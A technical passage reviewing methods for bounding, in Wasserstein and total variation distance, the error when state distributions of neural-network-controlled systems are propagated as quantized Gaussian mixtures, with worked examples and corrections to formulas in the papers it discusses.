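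There is a simple way around this. Going from f#Q to f#P and then to f#D gives

W_ρ(f#Q, f#D) ≤ Lθ + W_ρ(f#P, f#D),

where L is a Lipschitz constant of f. The first theorem bounds the last term, so the total is 0.1 + 0.426 = 0.526. Figueiredo and colleagues use the same triangle inequality to prove that more points can remove the quantization error but not the effect of θ. Since both bounds are valid, one can compute both and keep the smaller. Theorem 5.1 has the advantage when θ is large and f is bounded, because its β terms don't grow with θ.

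### Trading slope for a constant

A Lipschitz constant L always gives a valid pair, α = L^ρ and β = 0, and the bound in Theorem 5.1 then reduces to L(θ + θ_d). (A footnote in the paper gives α = L, which is correct only for ρ = 1.) The advantage of norm linearization is that each location can have its own pair, chosen from many valid ones.

Figueiredo and colleagues illustrate this with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^{−x}) at the location c = 5, with ρ = 2. Three pairs are valid for all x:

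- α = 0.25² and β = 0. The steepest slope of the sigmoid is 0.25, at x = 0.
- α = 0.13² and β = 0. What matters is the slope of the straight line from the point at c = 5 to another point of the graph, and the steepest such line has a slope of about 0.125.
- α = 0.09² and β = 0.4. The sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, so an allowance of 0.4 leaves less for the slope to cover.

The cell's probability determines whether the third pair improves on the second. Suppose this location has the largest α in the partition, its cell has probability 0.01, and θ + θ_d is 1. The second pair contributes 0.0169 to the squared bound. The third contributes 0.0081 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.0121 if the other locations have an α of at most 0.0081. If the cell had probability 0.5, the third pair would contribute 0.208.

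Optimizing over all pairs is generally intractable, so the paper's algorithm considers only (α_k, 0) and (0, β_k) for each location. It starts with β = 0 everywhere, then replaces each α with the corresponding β, in descending order of α_k, as long as the bound falls. In an example with three locations, θ + θ_d = 0.5 and ρ = 2. Location A has α = 100, β = 4 and probability 0.001. Location B has α = 4, β = 1 and probability 0.199. Location C has α = 1, β = 1 and probability 0.8.

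| Locations that use β | Squared bound | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 × 0.25 = 25 | 5.00 |
| A | 4 × 0.25 + 0.004 = 1.004 | 1.00 |
| A and B | 1 × 0.25 + 0.004 + 0.199 = 0.453 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.004 + 0.199 + 0.8 = 1.003 | 1.00 |

The algorithm returns 0.67. The steep but improbable location A would have made the bound more than seven times as large.

With N locations there are 2^N ways to choose, but the best choice is always one of the N + 1 in this ordering, because once α_max is fixed, using β for a location with a smaller α only adds to the bound.

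However, stopping early can miss the best choice. If two locations both have α = 100, replacing one leaves α_max at 100 and adds a β term, so the algorithm stops immediately at 5. Computing all N + 1 candidates avoids this and takes hardly any extra time.

The pseudocode also computes its first candidate incorrectly, as α_max(θ + θ_d) without taking the ρth root of α_max. For the sigmoid with ρ = 2 and θ + θ_d = 1, this gives 0.0625 instead of 0.25. The loop would then compare later candidates with a number that is too small, and could return that number as a bound.

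The choice is easier for a known distribution. Theorem 5.2 has a separate term for each cell, so one takes the smaller of α_k q_k and π_k β_k in each cell.

### Computing the pairs from linear bounds

Linear bound propagation supplies β most directly. On a box-shaped region, it gives vectors b⁻ and b⁺ such that b⁻ ≤ f(x) − f(c) ≤ b⁺ in every coordinate. Figueiredo and colleagues set β to the larger of ‖b⁻‖^ρ and ‖b⁺‖^ρ, taking the maximum over regions if there are several.

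This formula is not valid in more than one dimension. Let f(x) = (−ReLU(x), ReLU(x)) on the interval from −1 to 1, with c = 0. The tightest bounds are b⁻ = (−1, 0) and b⁺ = (0, 1), and both have norm 1. At x = 1, however, the first coordinate is at its lower bound and the second is at its upper bound, so the difference f(x) − f(c) is (−1, 1), which has norm √2.

The correct version takes the larger of |b⁻_i| and |b⁺_i| in each coordinate before computing the norm, like the r_i in the total variation bound. In the example this gives √2.

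The formula for α has the same problem. It assumes linear bounds without a constant term, A⁻(x − c) ≤ f(x) − f(c) ≤ A⁺(x − c), and uses the larger of ‖A⁻‖^ρ and ‖A⁺‖^ρ. For example, let g(x) = 2ReLU(x − ½) and f(x) = (−g(x), g(x)) for x between 0 and 1, with c = 0. Since g(x) lies between 0 and x, we can take A⁻ = (−1, 0) and A⁺ = (0, 1). The formula gives a slope of 1, but the slope of f from x = 0 to x = 1 is √2. The sound version is α = ‖M‖^ρ, where each entry M_ij is the larger of |A⁻_ij| and |A⁺_ij|.

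In the Euclidean norm, any mix of coordinates from the two bounds has a squared norm of at most ‖b⁻‖² + ‖b⁺‖², which is at most twice the larger term. The same argument applies to the slopes, so with ρ = 2, doubling the printed α and β makes them valid and increases the final bound by a factor of at most √2. The copy of the paper on co-author Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani's website has the same two formulas.

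A second difficulty is that these bounds don't exist when c lies inside the region, unless the network f is linear there. In one dimension, both bounding lines have to pass through (c, f(c)). If their slopes differ, they cross there, so the upper line is below the lower one on one side of c. The slopes must therefore be equal, so f must be linear on the whole region. The same is true in higher dimensions. CROWN's lines have constant terms to avoid this problem.

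One remedy is to keep the constants. If f(x) − f(c) lies between A⁻(x − c) − g⁻ and A⁺(x − c) + g⁺ with nonnegative g⁻ and g⁺, let g be their larger value in each coordinate. Then ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ ≤ ‖M‖‖x − c‖ + ‖g‖. For ρ = 2, squaring this gives the valid pair

α = (1 + η)‖M‖², β = (1 + 1/η)‖g‖²,

for any η > 0. A small η favours α and a large one favours β.

Another remedy is to bound the derivatives. The Jacobian of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices with the slopes of the ReLUs in between, each of which is 0, 1 or undetermined on the region. Let K_ij be an upper bound on the size of the Jacobian's entry (i, j) over the region. If the region contains the line segment from c to x, then

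|f_i(x) − f_i(c)| ≤ K_i1|x_1 − c_1| + … + K_id|x_d − c_d|,

and α = ‖K‖^ρ with β = 0 is valid even if c is in the middle. In the example network F(x) = ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(x), the derivative is 2s_1 − s_2 with slopes s_1 and s_2 between 0 and 1, so it lies between −1 and 2. This gives α = 4 for ρ = 2 on the whole interval from −1 to 1, which is the best possible at c = 0. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) refines the idea by bounding the Jacobian between linear functions of x instead of constants. Its purpose is to verify barrier functions, which certify that a controlled system stays in a safe set.

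Theorem 5.1 also needs α for points outside the cell of c. For a region S that doesn't contain c, one can bound ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ over S and divide by the distance from c to S. For the sigmoid at c = 5 and the region from −2 to −1, the difference is at most 0.874 and the distance is 6, so the slope is at most 0.146. This is also the largest bound over the whole line when the interval from −3 to 4 is split into regions of width 1, everything below −3 is one region, and derivative bounds are used near c. Narrower regions bring the overall bound closer to the true maximum slope of 0.125.

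### Networks as controllers, and tighter Lipschitz constants

When the network is a controller inside known dynamics, bounding the dynamics and controller together can give an error bound that shrinks where bounding them separately gives one that grows. Let f(x) = 1.2x − π(x), with the controller π(x) = ½ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x). The system is unstable without control, but the controller equals ½x, so the closed loop is 0.7x and errors shrink by 30% per step. Adding the separate Lipschitz constants of the two parts gives 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7, so the resulting bound would grow by 70% per step.

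Applying linear bound propagation to the whole closed loop gives the exact slope, 0.7, on any cell that doesn't cross 0. On a cell that does, both ReLU slopes are undetermined, so the derivative is only bounded between 0.2 and 1.2. Placing a cell boundary at 0 makes the bounds exact again.

Other methods of bounding slopes can also supply α. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard, as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes. The most popular upper bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices. For F, this gives √5 × √2 ≈ 3.16, although the true constant is 2. The paper derives a family of closed-form bounds that improve on earlier scalable ones.

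LipSDP gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. It uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices, to combine the slope limits of all the activation functions in one matrix inequality. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a version that requires one of the matrices to be diagonal, because other researchers had found counterexamples to the original version, which used a full matrix.

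These constants apply to the whole input space, whereas Theorem 5.2 benefits most from local ones. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes local constants by narrowing each neuron's slope limits on a given input region. It first bounds how far the neuron's input can move from its value at the region's centre. For F on the interval from 0 to 1, one ReLU's input, 2x + 1, is 2 at the centre and changes by at most 1, so it stays between 1 and 3 and the ReLU's slope is always 1. The other ReLU's input stays between 0 and 1, so its slope is also 1, and the derivative of F is 2 − 1 = 1. The paper proves that narrower slope limits never make the Lipschitz bound worse.

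### How the placement of points affects the bound

Figueiredo and colleagues compared optimized and uniform grids of points for functions in one to four dimensions. Each function f multiplies every coordinate by a fixed factor and clips the result to [−2, 2], or to [−1, 1] in one dimension. The optimized grid minimizes the quantization error θ_d, and the uniform grid is the optimized one with its points respaced evenly along each axis. The table gives the bounds on the 2-Wasserstein error after applying f.

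| Dimensions | Grid | 10 points | 100 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Optimized | 0.273 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 1 | Uniform | 0.336 | 0.049 | 0.017 |
| 2 | Optimized | 0.194 | 0.072 | 0.025 |
| 2 | Uniform | 0.383 | 0.157 | 0.054 |
| 3 | Optimized | 0.198 | 0.082 | 0.041 |
| 3 | Uniform | 0.543 | 0.353 | 0.180 |
| 4 | Optimized | 0.804 | 0.408 | 0.211 |
| 4 | Uniform | 1.847 | 0.794 | 0.616 |

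In four dimensions with 1,000 points, the optimized grid reduces the bound from 0.616 to 0.211. With 5 points, the two grids have the same bound in two, three and four dimensions. In four dimensions that bound is 1.868, exactly what a single point at the mean would give, so the grid probably had only one point.

The functions are simple enough to check the slopes behind these numbers. In one dimension, f multiplies x by 3 before the cut-off, the distribution is N(0, 1), and the reported bound for 5 points is 0.5085. The formula for a known distribution gives the same four digits when each α_k is chosen to hold on the whole line. Theorem 5.2 requires α_k to hold only within its cell, and f varies only on the middle of the five cells, so choosing each α_k for its own cell lowers the bound to 0.36. Since the whole-line slopes are true slopes, the match also suggests that the invalid formula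 for α didn't affect the table.

The four-dimensional example shows that the best grid for θ_d can also have many values along a coordinate that barely affects f, which is a further weakness. In this example, f multiplies the coordinates by 3, 0.001, 1.1 and 2.2, and their variances are 0.02, 0.5, 0.001 and 0.2. The grid has about 22 values along the second coordinate, where the variance is largest, and 15 along the fourth, even though the factor of 0.001 nearly removes the second coordinate's effect. The first coordinate hardly matters either, because nearly all of its probability lies where f is cut off at 2.

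With 200 values along the fourth coordinate, 5 along the third and one along each of the others, the error after f is only about 0.013. A bound with a single α does not reflect this improvement, because it multiplies the squared distance in every direction by the square of the steepest slope, 2.2². The bound would need a separate slope for each coordinate. The entries K_ij contain this information, so one could use them to rescale the coordinates before choosing the grid.

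Figueiredo and colleagues also prove that the quantization error after f can be made as small as one likes, even with equal cubes. For a target ε, their sufficient number of cubes is

(2^{1/ρ} L d^{1/ρ} s / ε)^d,

where s is the side of a large cube that holds nearly all of the probability. With ρ = 2, L = 1, s = 8 and ε = 0.1, this is 25,600 in two dimensions and 2.6 billion in four. They call the rate conservative because it ignores both local slopes and where the probability lies.

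### Keeping the covariance of each component

The linearization in the older filters preserves the shape of every component, which quantization discards, and its error can also be formally bounded. The bound below follows from the definition of the Wasserstein distance, but there seems to be no published theorem in exactly this form.

Take a component G = N(m, S) and an affine function h(x) = Ax + b as a surrogate for f. The next component is N(Am + b, ASAᵀ + Σ). To bound its error, draw X from G and add the same noise to f(X) and h(X). This gives a transport plan between the true output and the new component, so

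W_ρ^ρ ≤ E‖f(X) − h(X)‖^ρ.

The ρ-th power of the error is therefore at most the average ρ-th power of the gap between f and h. For a mixture with weights w_i, each component can have its own surrogate h_i, and the bound becomes the sum of the components' averages, weighted by w_i.

The worst place for a component is on a kink. Let X have distribution N(0, s²) and let f be the ReLU function. The best slope is ½, and since ReLU(x) − ½x = ½|x|, the gap that remains is

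½|x| − b.

With ρ = 2, the best constant is the mean, b = 0.399s, and the root-mean-square gap is the standard deviation of ½|X|, or 0.301s. Because ReLU and h both increase with x, the transport plan is optimal, so 0.301s is the exact distance before the noise is added. Quantization needs three points for a similar error of 0.308s.

The gap soon becomes negligible away from the kink. With h(x) = x, it is 0.076s for a component whose mean is two standard deviations to the right of the kink and 0.014s at three. Splitting is therefore most useful for components near a kink. If all components have width s, the fraction close to the kink is roughly proportional to s, and each of those has a squared error proportional to s². The total squared error is then proportional to s³, so halving s divides the error, which is its square root, by about 2.8, whereas halving the distance between quantization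 points only divides it by 2. However, replacing a wide Gaussian with narrower ones introduces its own error, which f can multiply by up to L.

*Nonlinearity and Uncertainty Informed Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixture Splitting* (2024) supports this choice of where to split. It compares ways to choose the split direction and finds that measures of nonlinearity weighted by uncertainty work best. The average gap already includes this weighting, and it doesn't need second derivatives, which are useless for ReLU networks.

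The average gap for a whole network has no simple formula, but linear bounds can limit it. On the single cell from −3s to 3s, the lines ½x and ½x + 1.5s enclose ReLU. If h is the line halfway between them, the gap on this cell is at most 0.75s, which is two and a half times the smallest possible average gap. Splitting the cell at 0 makes the bounds on f − h exact on both halves, so one can choose the better constant term for h and average the gap over the Gaussian. Outside the cells, a Lipschitz constant limits how fast the gap can grow. The cells are used only to compute the certificate, so refining them doesn't add components to the mixture.

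The disadvantage is that the components no longer share the covariance Σ, so a single rotated grid may not suit all of them.

Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues (2023), in *Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks*, come closest to this approach. They propagate a Gaussian mixture through a trained network, splitting and merging components, and use a Wasserstein criterion to decide when to split. They prove that the estimated output distribution converges. The average gap instead gives a numerical bound for the specific mixture being propagated, provided that its starting distribution is exact. If the true distribution is only known to lie within θ of the mixture, the bound increases by Lθ.

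## Gaussian mixtures with a Wasserstein radius over many steps (2025)

In their 2025 paper on systems with additive noise, Adams and colleagues apply the bound for an uncertain input distribution repeatedly, so that the output error of one step becomes the input uncertainty of the next. Each step produces a Gaussian mixture and a radius θ_t, which bounds the mixture's distance from the true state distribution.

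### Uncertain starting and noise distributions

The total variation method assumes we know the starting and noise distributions exactly, but engineers usually estimate both from data. Adams and colleagues require only a Gaussian mixture estimate of each distribution and a radius. The true starting distribution must lie within θ_0 of the mixture P̂_0, and the true noise distribution Ω within θ_ω of the mixture Ω̂.

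For example, suppose Ω̂ is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, but the true noise is uniform with the same mean and variance. The 2-Wasserstein distance between them is about 0.021, so a radius of 0.03 covers this case. It also covers the same Gaussian with its mean shifted from zero to 0.03. If θ_ω comes from a statistical estimate that holds with 95% confidence, the guarantee for the state also holds only with 95% confidence.

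The noise distribution may change from step to step as long as it stays within its ball, but the noise must be independent of the current state. For example, a disturbance that grows with a vehicle's speed would violate this assumption.

The proof that the method works over many steps is by induction. Suppose the ball of radius θ_t around P̂_t contains every possible state distribution at step t. Take the largest distance from P̂_{t+1} that any distribution in this ball can reach in one step, under any allowed noise. If θ_{t+1} is at least this large, the ball of radius θ_{t+1} around P̂_{t+1} contains every possible state distribution at step t + 1.

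### One step of the algorithm

Each step has five parts:

1. Quantize P̂_t on a grid along the eigenvectors of its components' shared covariance.
2. Apply f to each grid point and keep the weights.
3. If there are too many points, cluster them into N groups and replace each group with one point.
4. Add the estimated noise Ω̂, which turns every point into a Gaussian.
5. Compute the new radius.

Take P̂_0 = N(0, 1), f(x) = ½ReLU(x), estimated noise N(0, 0.01), and the radii θ_0 = 0.05 and θ_ω = 0.03. The best four points for N(0, 1) are ±0.453, with weight 0.337 each, and ±1.510, with weight 0.163 each. The function f sends both negative points to 0 and the positive ones to 0.226 and 0.755. To get down to two points, we merge 0 and 0.226 into their weighted mean, 0.091. Adding the noise gives

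P̂_1 = 0.837 N(0.091, 0.01) + 0.163 N(0.755, 0.01).

If the noise estimate is a mixture, every point becomes a copy of that mixture. In the quadruple-tank experiment below, the noise has two components, so ten points after compression become twenty Gaussians. Adams and colleagues assume that all noise components have the same covariance, so that a single rotated grid is still enough for the next step.

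### The four sources of error in the radius

Without compression, Proposition 2 of the paper gives the new radius as

θ_{t+1} = θ_ω + [α_max (θ_t + θ_d)^ρ + Σ_k π_k β_k]^{1/ρ}.

Each term has a separate origin:

- θ_t is the error from earlier steps, including the uncertainty about the starting distribution.
- θ_d is the quantization error of the current mixture.
- α_max and the β_k come from the norm linearization of f, which linear bound propagation supplies. They include both the real steepness of f and the looseness of the linear bounds.
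- θ_ω is the uncertainty about the noise distribution.

The part in brackets is the earlier bound for an uncertain input distribution, so only the noise term needs a new argument. Let Y have the true distribution after f and Ŷ the approximate one, and let ω and ω̂ be the true and estimated noise. Under the optimal transport plan for (Y, Ŷ) and, independently, the optimal plan for (ω, ω̂), the distance between Y + ω and Ŷ + ω̂ is at most ‖Y − Ŷ‖ + ‖ω − ω̂‖. By Minkowski's inequality, the triangle inequality for L^p norms, the Wasserstein distance between the sums is at most the sum of the two Wasserstein distances. If the noise distribution is known exactly, θ_ω is zero and adding the noise does not increase the bound.

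In the example, f has slope at most ½, so with ρ = 2 we can use α_max = ¼ and β_k = 0. The quantization error is √0.118 = 0.343, so the radius before compression is 0.03 + ½(0.05 + 0.343) = 0.226. The alternative described earlier, which treats P̂_0 as known and adds ½θ_0 separately, would reduce this to 0.176.

### Why the noise needs no grid

The other 2025 method, by Figueiredo and colleagues, handles the more general system x_{t+1} = f(x_t, ω_t), where the noise need not be additive. It quantizes the state and the noise together, so a two-dimensional state with two-dimensional noise needs a four-dimensional grid. With ten values along each axis, that grid has 10,000 points. The method by Adams and colleagues, with additive noise, needs a grid only for the state, which has 100 points at the same spacing.

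Figueiredo and colleagues also describe a version for systems in which the state and the noise contribute separate terms. It uses one grid for each but still combines every state point with every noise point, so 100 points in each grid again require 10,000 sums. In *Quantization of Probability Distributions via Divide-and-Conquer*, Bilgin, Hallqvist Elias and colleagues (2025) study how discrete approximations behave under repeated arithmetic of this kind in one dimension, and bound the approximations' initial error in 1-Wasserstein distance.

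Leaving the noise continuous also avoids the error that discretizing it would add at every step. In the pendulum experiment below, the noise has variances 0.0001 and 0.0005. A good grid of 100 points would approximate it with an error of about 0.003, which would add about 0.07 to the radius over 20 steps.

The saving depends on the noise being additive. If friction in the pendulum were random, for example, its effect would depend on the speed, so the next state's distribution would not be a fixed Gaussian shifted to f(x).

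### Compression and its cost

Compressing the mixture keeps computation manageable in later steps. On a grid of 1,000 points, reducing it from 1,000 Gaussians to ten cuts the number of probabilities to compute from a million to 10,000.

Suppose there are points y_1, …, y_M with weights w_i after applying f, and compression replaces them with z_1, …, z_N with weights v_j. The cost θ_c of this replacement is the Wasserstein distance between two finite sets of weighted points. Its ρ-th power is the minimum of

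Σ_i Σ_j γ_ij ‖y_i − z_j‖^ρ,

where γ_ij ≥ 0 is the mass that moves from y_i to z_j. The mass leaving y_i must add up to w_i, and the mass arriving at z_j must add up to v_j. This is a linear program, which Adams and colleagues solve with standard methods. With 1,000 points and ten replacements it has 10,000 unknowns.

The program is unnecessary if every point moves to its nearest replacement and each v_j is the total weight that arrives at z_j. No plan can then give a smaller value, by the same argument as for Voronoi cells, so θ_c^ρ is Σ_i w_i ‖y_i − z_{j(i)}‖^ρ, where z_{j(i)} is the replacement nearest to y_i. In the example, the point at 0 moves by 0.091 and the point at 0.226 moves by 0.135, and θ_c is 0.102.

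Adams and colleagues choose the replacements by N-means clustering of the points' positions. The clustering should also account for the weights. If a point at 0 has weight 0.98 and a point at 1 has weight 0.02, replacing them with the midpoint gives a 2-Wasserstein error of 0.5, while using the weighted mean, 0.02, gives an error of only 0.14. Adams and colleagues' later software package, *discretize_distributions*, uses weighted clustering when it merges redundant points.

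**The order of the steps.** The printed algorithm adds the compression cost in the wrong place. It puts θ_t + θ_c into Proposition 2 instead of θ_t, as if compression had happened before f. But compression happens after f, so f can't shrink this error. Let D be the points after f and D′ the compressed ones. By the triangle inequality, for any Q in the ball around P̂_t,

W_ρ(f#Q, D′) ≤ W_ρ(f#Q, D) + W_ρ(D, D′).

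The last term is θ_c, and the correct radius is therefore

θ_{t+1} = θ_ω + [α_max (θ_t + θ_d)^ρ + Σ_k π_k β_k]^{1/ρ} + θ_c.

In the example this gives 0.226 + 0.102 = 0.328, while the printed version gives 0.277.

For a contracting f, the printed radius can be smaller than the true error. Suppose the state is −1 or 1 with equal probability, f(x) = ½x, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 and known exactly. Two grid points represent the state without error, and f moves them to −0.5 and 0.5. If compression replaces them with a single point at 0, θ_c is 0.5. The printed algorithm halves this to 0.25, but the true distance between the next state distribution and the compressed approximation is at least 0.48. For an f with slope 2, the printed radius would be valid but count the compression error twice.

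The conference version by Adams and colleagues, published in December 2025, has the same line. If the experiments followed it, the compression part of the radius is too small for the contracting systems. The effect on the pendulum would be small, because the slope in that experiment is close to 1.

The bound measures the compression error before the noise blurs the points, so it can overstate the error. Suppose compression merges two equally likely points, 0 and 0.01, into one at 0.005, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The Wasserstein distance between the original and compressed distributions is 0.005 before the noise is added, but only about 0.0001 afterward, because the two overlapping Gaussians are almost indistinguishable from a single one.

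Clustering the Gaussians directly would use this overlap but would need a bound that allows mass to move between components. Adams and colleagues name better compression of Gaussian mixtures and less conservative norm linearization as their two directions for future work. Grids designed for large mixtures could reduce the need for compression. Alwash developed the multi-grid method described earlier partly for this reason, tested it in up to 60 dimensions, and applied it to uncertainty propagation for a linear system and a Dubins car.

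### Results after 20 steps

Adams and colleagues report radii in 2-Wasserstein distance for three systems:

- The pendulum system is the network mentioned at the start, with two hidden layers of 64 sigmoid units. Its state starts near (−2, 0.8).
- The quadruple tank is a four-dimensional model of a laboratory process with four connected water tanks.
- The double spiral is a two-dimensional system that shrinks the state by a factor of 0.8 and rotates it by 22.5 degrees. The direction of rotation depends on the sign of the first coordinate.

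The table gives the radius after 20 steps for different numbers of grid points and of points kept after compression. The starting and noise radii were both 0.001 for the pendulum and 0.01 for the other two systems.

| Grid points | Kept after compression | Network pendulum | Quadruple tank | Double spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.554 | 0.524 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.492 | 0.437 | 0.110 |
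| 10 | 10 | 0.447 | 0.400 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.466 | 0.456 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.423 | 0.393 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.424 | 0.418 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.392 | 0.369 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.355 | 0.325 | 0.093 |

For the pendulum, using 100 times as many grid points and keeping ten times as many points after compression reduces the radius by only about a third. Adams and colleagues conclude that 100 grid points are enough, because increasing the number to 1,000 gains little.

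Compression probably limits the gain. When it leaves only one point, the mixture is a single Gaussian with the noise covariance, so its quantization error is easy to estimate. With 1,000 grid points, this error is about 0.001 per step for the pendulum, or roughly 0.02 over 20 steps. Uncertainty about the starting and noise distributions accounts for another 0.02. Most of the remaining 0.38 must come from compression.

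**The effect of uncertain distributions.** In a second set of runs, Adams and colleagues varied θ_0 and θ_ω between 0.001 and 0.1, with 100 grid points. The caption lists 10 points after compression, but the results match the rows for 5 points. With the same starting and noise radii as in the table above, the results are 0.423, 0.393 and 0.099. The conference version has the same caption.

Simple linear formulas reproduce all 27 radii to within 0.005:

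| System | Radius after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Network pendulum | 0.40 + 1.1 θ_0 + 20.9 θ_ω |
| Quadruple tank | 0.354 + 3.94 θ_ω |
| Double spiral | 0.05 + 0.01 θ_0 + 4.94 θ_ω |

The constants come from quantization and compression. For the tank with θ_ω = 0.01, they account for 0.354 of the total of 0.393, so a better noise estimate would barely reduce it. When θ_ω is 0.1, uncertain noise dominates, and the noise term accounts for 2.09 of the pendulum's radius of 2.49.

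The radius is linear in θ_ω, and for the pendulum the 20 steps contribute almost equally to it. Adams and colleagues instead attribute the sharp increase at θ_ω = 0.1 to an exponential accumulation of noise uncertainty over time. The formulas are consistent with each step multiplying the inherited error by a fixed slope of about 1.004 for the pendulum, 0.75 for the tank and 0.8 for the double spiral.

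A noise radius of 0.1 is also very large for the pendulum, whose estimated noise has a root-mean-square size of only 0.024. The ball includes noise that pushes the state by 0.1 in the same direction at every step. With a slope near 1, twenty such pushes could move the state by about 2, which explains most of the radius.

If the noise has mean zero, a tighter bound is possible for ρ = 2. The difference ω − ω̂ then has mean zero and is independent of the error in the state, so the squares of the two errors add instead of the errors themselves. With the slope and constant from the pendulum formula, this would reduce the radius from 2.49 to about 0.76.

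The pendulum's slope of 1.004 must be accurate because any error in it compounds over 20 steps. Adams and colleagues compute α by the procedure of Figueiredo and colleagues, so the error in that procedure's printed formula matters here. Doubling α, the simple correction for ρ = 2, multiplies the slope by √2 at every step, or by 1,024 over 20 steps. A useful certificate would therefore need the sharper, entry-by-entry correction. Adams and colleagues already attribute the slow growth of the pendulum's radius to the difficulty of bounding the network tightly over the whole state space.

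The double spiral's map, as printed, jumps where the first coordinate is zero. It rotates the nearby states (0, −0.5) and (0.001, −0.5) in opposite directions, so their images are 0.31 apart. A slope of 0.8 is therefore not valid across this line, even though the map multiplies every state's distance from the origin by exactly 0.8. A valid norm linearization would need a larger α or a positive β to account for the jump.

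**Comparison with a single point.** A further check is to ignore the mixture and follow one state through f without noise. Let r_t be the root-mean-square distance between the random state and this path. If the noise has mean zero and total variance s², and f has slope at most L from the points on the path, then

r_{t+1}² ≤ L² r_t² + s².

For the pendulum, L = 1.004 and s² = 0.0006 give a distance of at most 0.12 after 20 steps, so a point mass at the end of the path would have a smaller guaranteed error than the mixture, whose radius is 0.40 even with θ_0 and θ_ω set to zero. For the tank, the point mass would have an error of at most 0.22, and the mixture's radius, again with both terms set to zero, is 0.35.

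The single point has the tighter bound here because its bound adds the squares of independent random displacements, whereas the mixture's bound adds the quantization and compression errors as if they all pointed in the same direction. Twenty displacements of size 0.024 give about 0.11 if we add their squares and take the square root, and 0.48 if we add them directly.

The mixtures are probably much more accurate than a single point. In Adams and colleagues' plots, samples from the mixtures closely resemble simulations of the true systems, and the double-spiral mixture reproduces the two separate peaks of the state distribution. But a radius larger than the spread of the state can't guarantee that the true distribution has two peaks, because the ball also contains distributions with a single peak. The radius does guarantee that the true mean lies within θ_t of the mixture's mean.

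## How the error bounds grow or settle over time

Over 20 steps, the factor by which f stretches or shrinks the error carried over from earlier steps already explains much of the difference between the pendulum and the two contracting systems. Over longer horizons, this factor determines whether a Wasserstein bound stays useful, whereas the total variation bound does not depend on it.

Write E_t for the total variation bound at step t, and a_t for the new error of that step, summed over the cells. Then

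E_{t+1} = E_t + a_t.

For the Wasserstein radius, suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L and that every location uses the pair α = L^ρ, β = 0. If the quantization error is at most ε at every step, the radius obeys

θ_{t+1} = L(θ_t + ε) + θ_ω,

where θ_ω is again the uncertainty about the noise distribution. The function f multiplies the old error by L before the noise uncertainty comes on top.

The total variation bound can never fall, and Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) describe its growth as at most linear. To keep the error below δ for T steps, each step may add only δ/T on average. The number of components grows like (1/ε)^d, where ε is the error added per step and d is the system's dimension. Doubling the horizon of a three-dimensional system therefore requires about eight times as many components at each step.

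### The limit for a contracting system

If L is below 1, the radius approaches a limit θ*. At the limit, one more step changes nothing, so θ* = L(θ* + ε) + θ_ω, and therefore

θ* = (θ_ω + Lε) / (1 − L).

Subtracting this equation from the recursion gives θ_{t+1} − θ* = L(θ_t − θ*), and hence

θ_t = θ* + L^t (θ_0 − θ*).

With L = 0.8, for example, the gap between the radius and its limit shrinks by 20% per step, and only about 1% remains after 20 steps. Uncertainty about the starting distribution fades in the same way, but uncertainty about the noise persists because it enters again at every step. Adams and colleagues prove this limit in Proposition 3 of their paper and conclude that the radius can shrink to zero only if the noise distribution is known exactly.

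The limit grows rapidly as L approaches 1. It is 5θ_ω when L is 0.8, 20θ_ω when L is 0.95 and 100θ_ω when L is 0.99.

Figueiredo and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2025 for the general system x_{t+1} = f(x_t, ω_t). Their Theorem 7.1 gives the limit Lε/(1 − L), where ε is the error from quantizing the state and noise together, and L bounds the slope of f in both. The theorem requires L < 1, which rules out additive noise. If f(x, ω) = g(x) + ω, moving ω by some amount moves the next state by the same amount, so L is at least 1 however strongly g contracts. Their version with separate state and noise terms requires only that g contracts. The error from discretizing the noise then replaces θ_ω in the formula.

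Both limits use the true Lipschitz constant L, but a program has only an upper bound on it. The proof of Proposition 3 assumes that the computed pairs (α, β) give a radius no larger than the one from L, but linear bound propagation doesn't guarantee this. If a network has L = 0.95 and the best provable bound is 1.05, the true error settles while the computed radius grows without limit. The pendulum's computed slope of about 1.004 is just above 1. A certified slope of 0.95 would reduce the contribution of the noise uncertainty after 20 steps from about 21 θ_ω to 13 θ_ω and keep it below 20 θ_ω over any number of steps.

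If compression costs at most θ_c at every step, the limit becomes (θ_ω + Lε + θ_c)/(1 − L).

### Both bounds on one example

As an example, suppose the dynamics are given by the one-unit network f(x) = 0.8 tanh(x), which has a maximum slope of 0.8 at x = 0. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 0.1, and we know both its distribution and the starting distribution exactly. Sixty cells of half-width 0.025 cover the range from −1.5 to 1.5. Since f stays between −0.8 and 0.8, the next state falls outside the cells with a probability of less than one in 100 billion, so we can ignore the tails.

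Within a cell, f(x) differs from its value at the centre by at most 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02. The total variation formula gives 0.080 for a shift of this size. Quantization moves each point by at most 0.025, so ε = 0.025 is a valid Wasserstein radius for every ρ.

| Step | Total variation bound | Wasserstein radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.398 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.797 | 0.089 |
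| 12 | 0.956 | 0.093 |
| 13 | 1.036 | 0.095 |
| 50 | 3.98 | just under 0.100 |

From step 13 on, the total variation bound is above 1, so it gives no information. The Wasserstein radius stays below 0.1, which is smaller than the state's standard deviation of about 0.16 once that settles.

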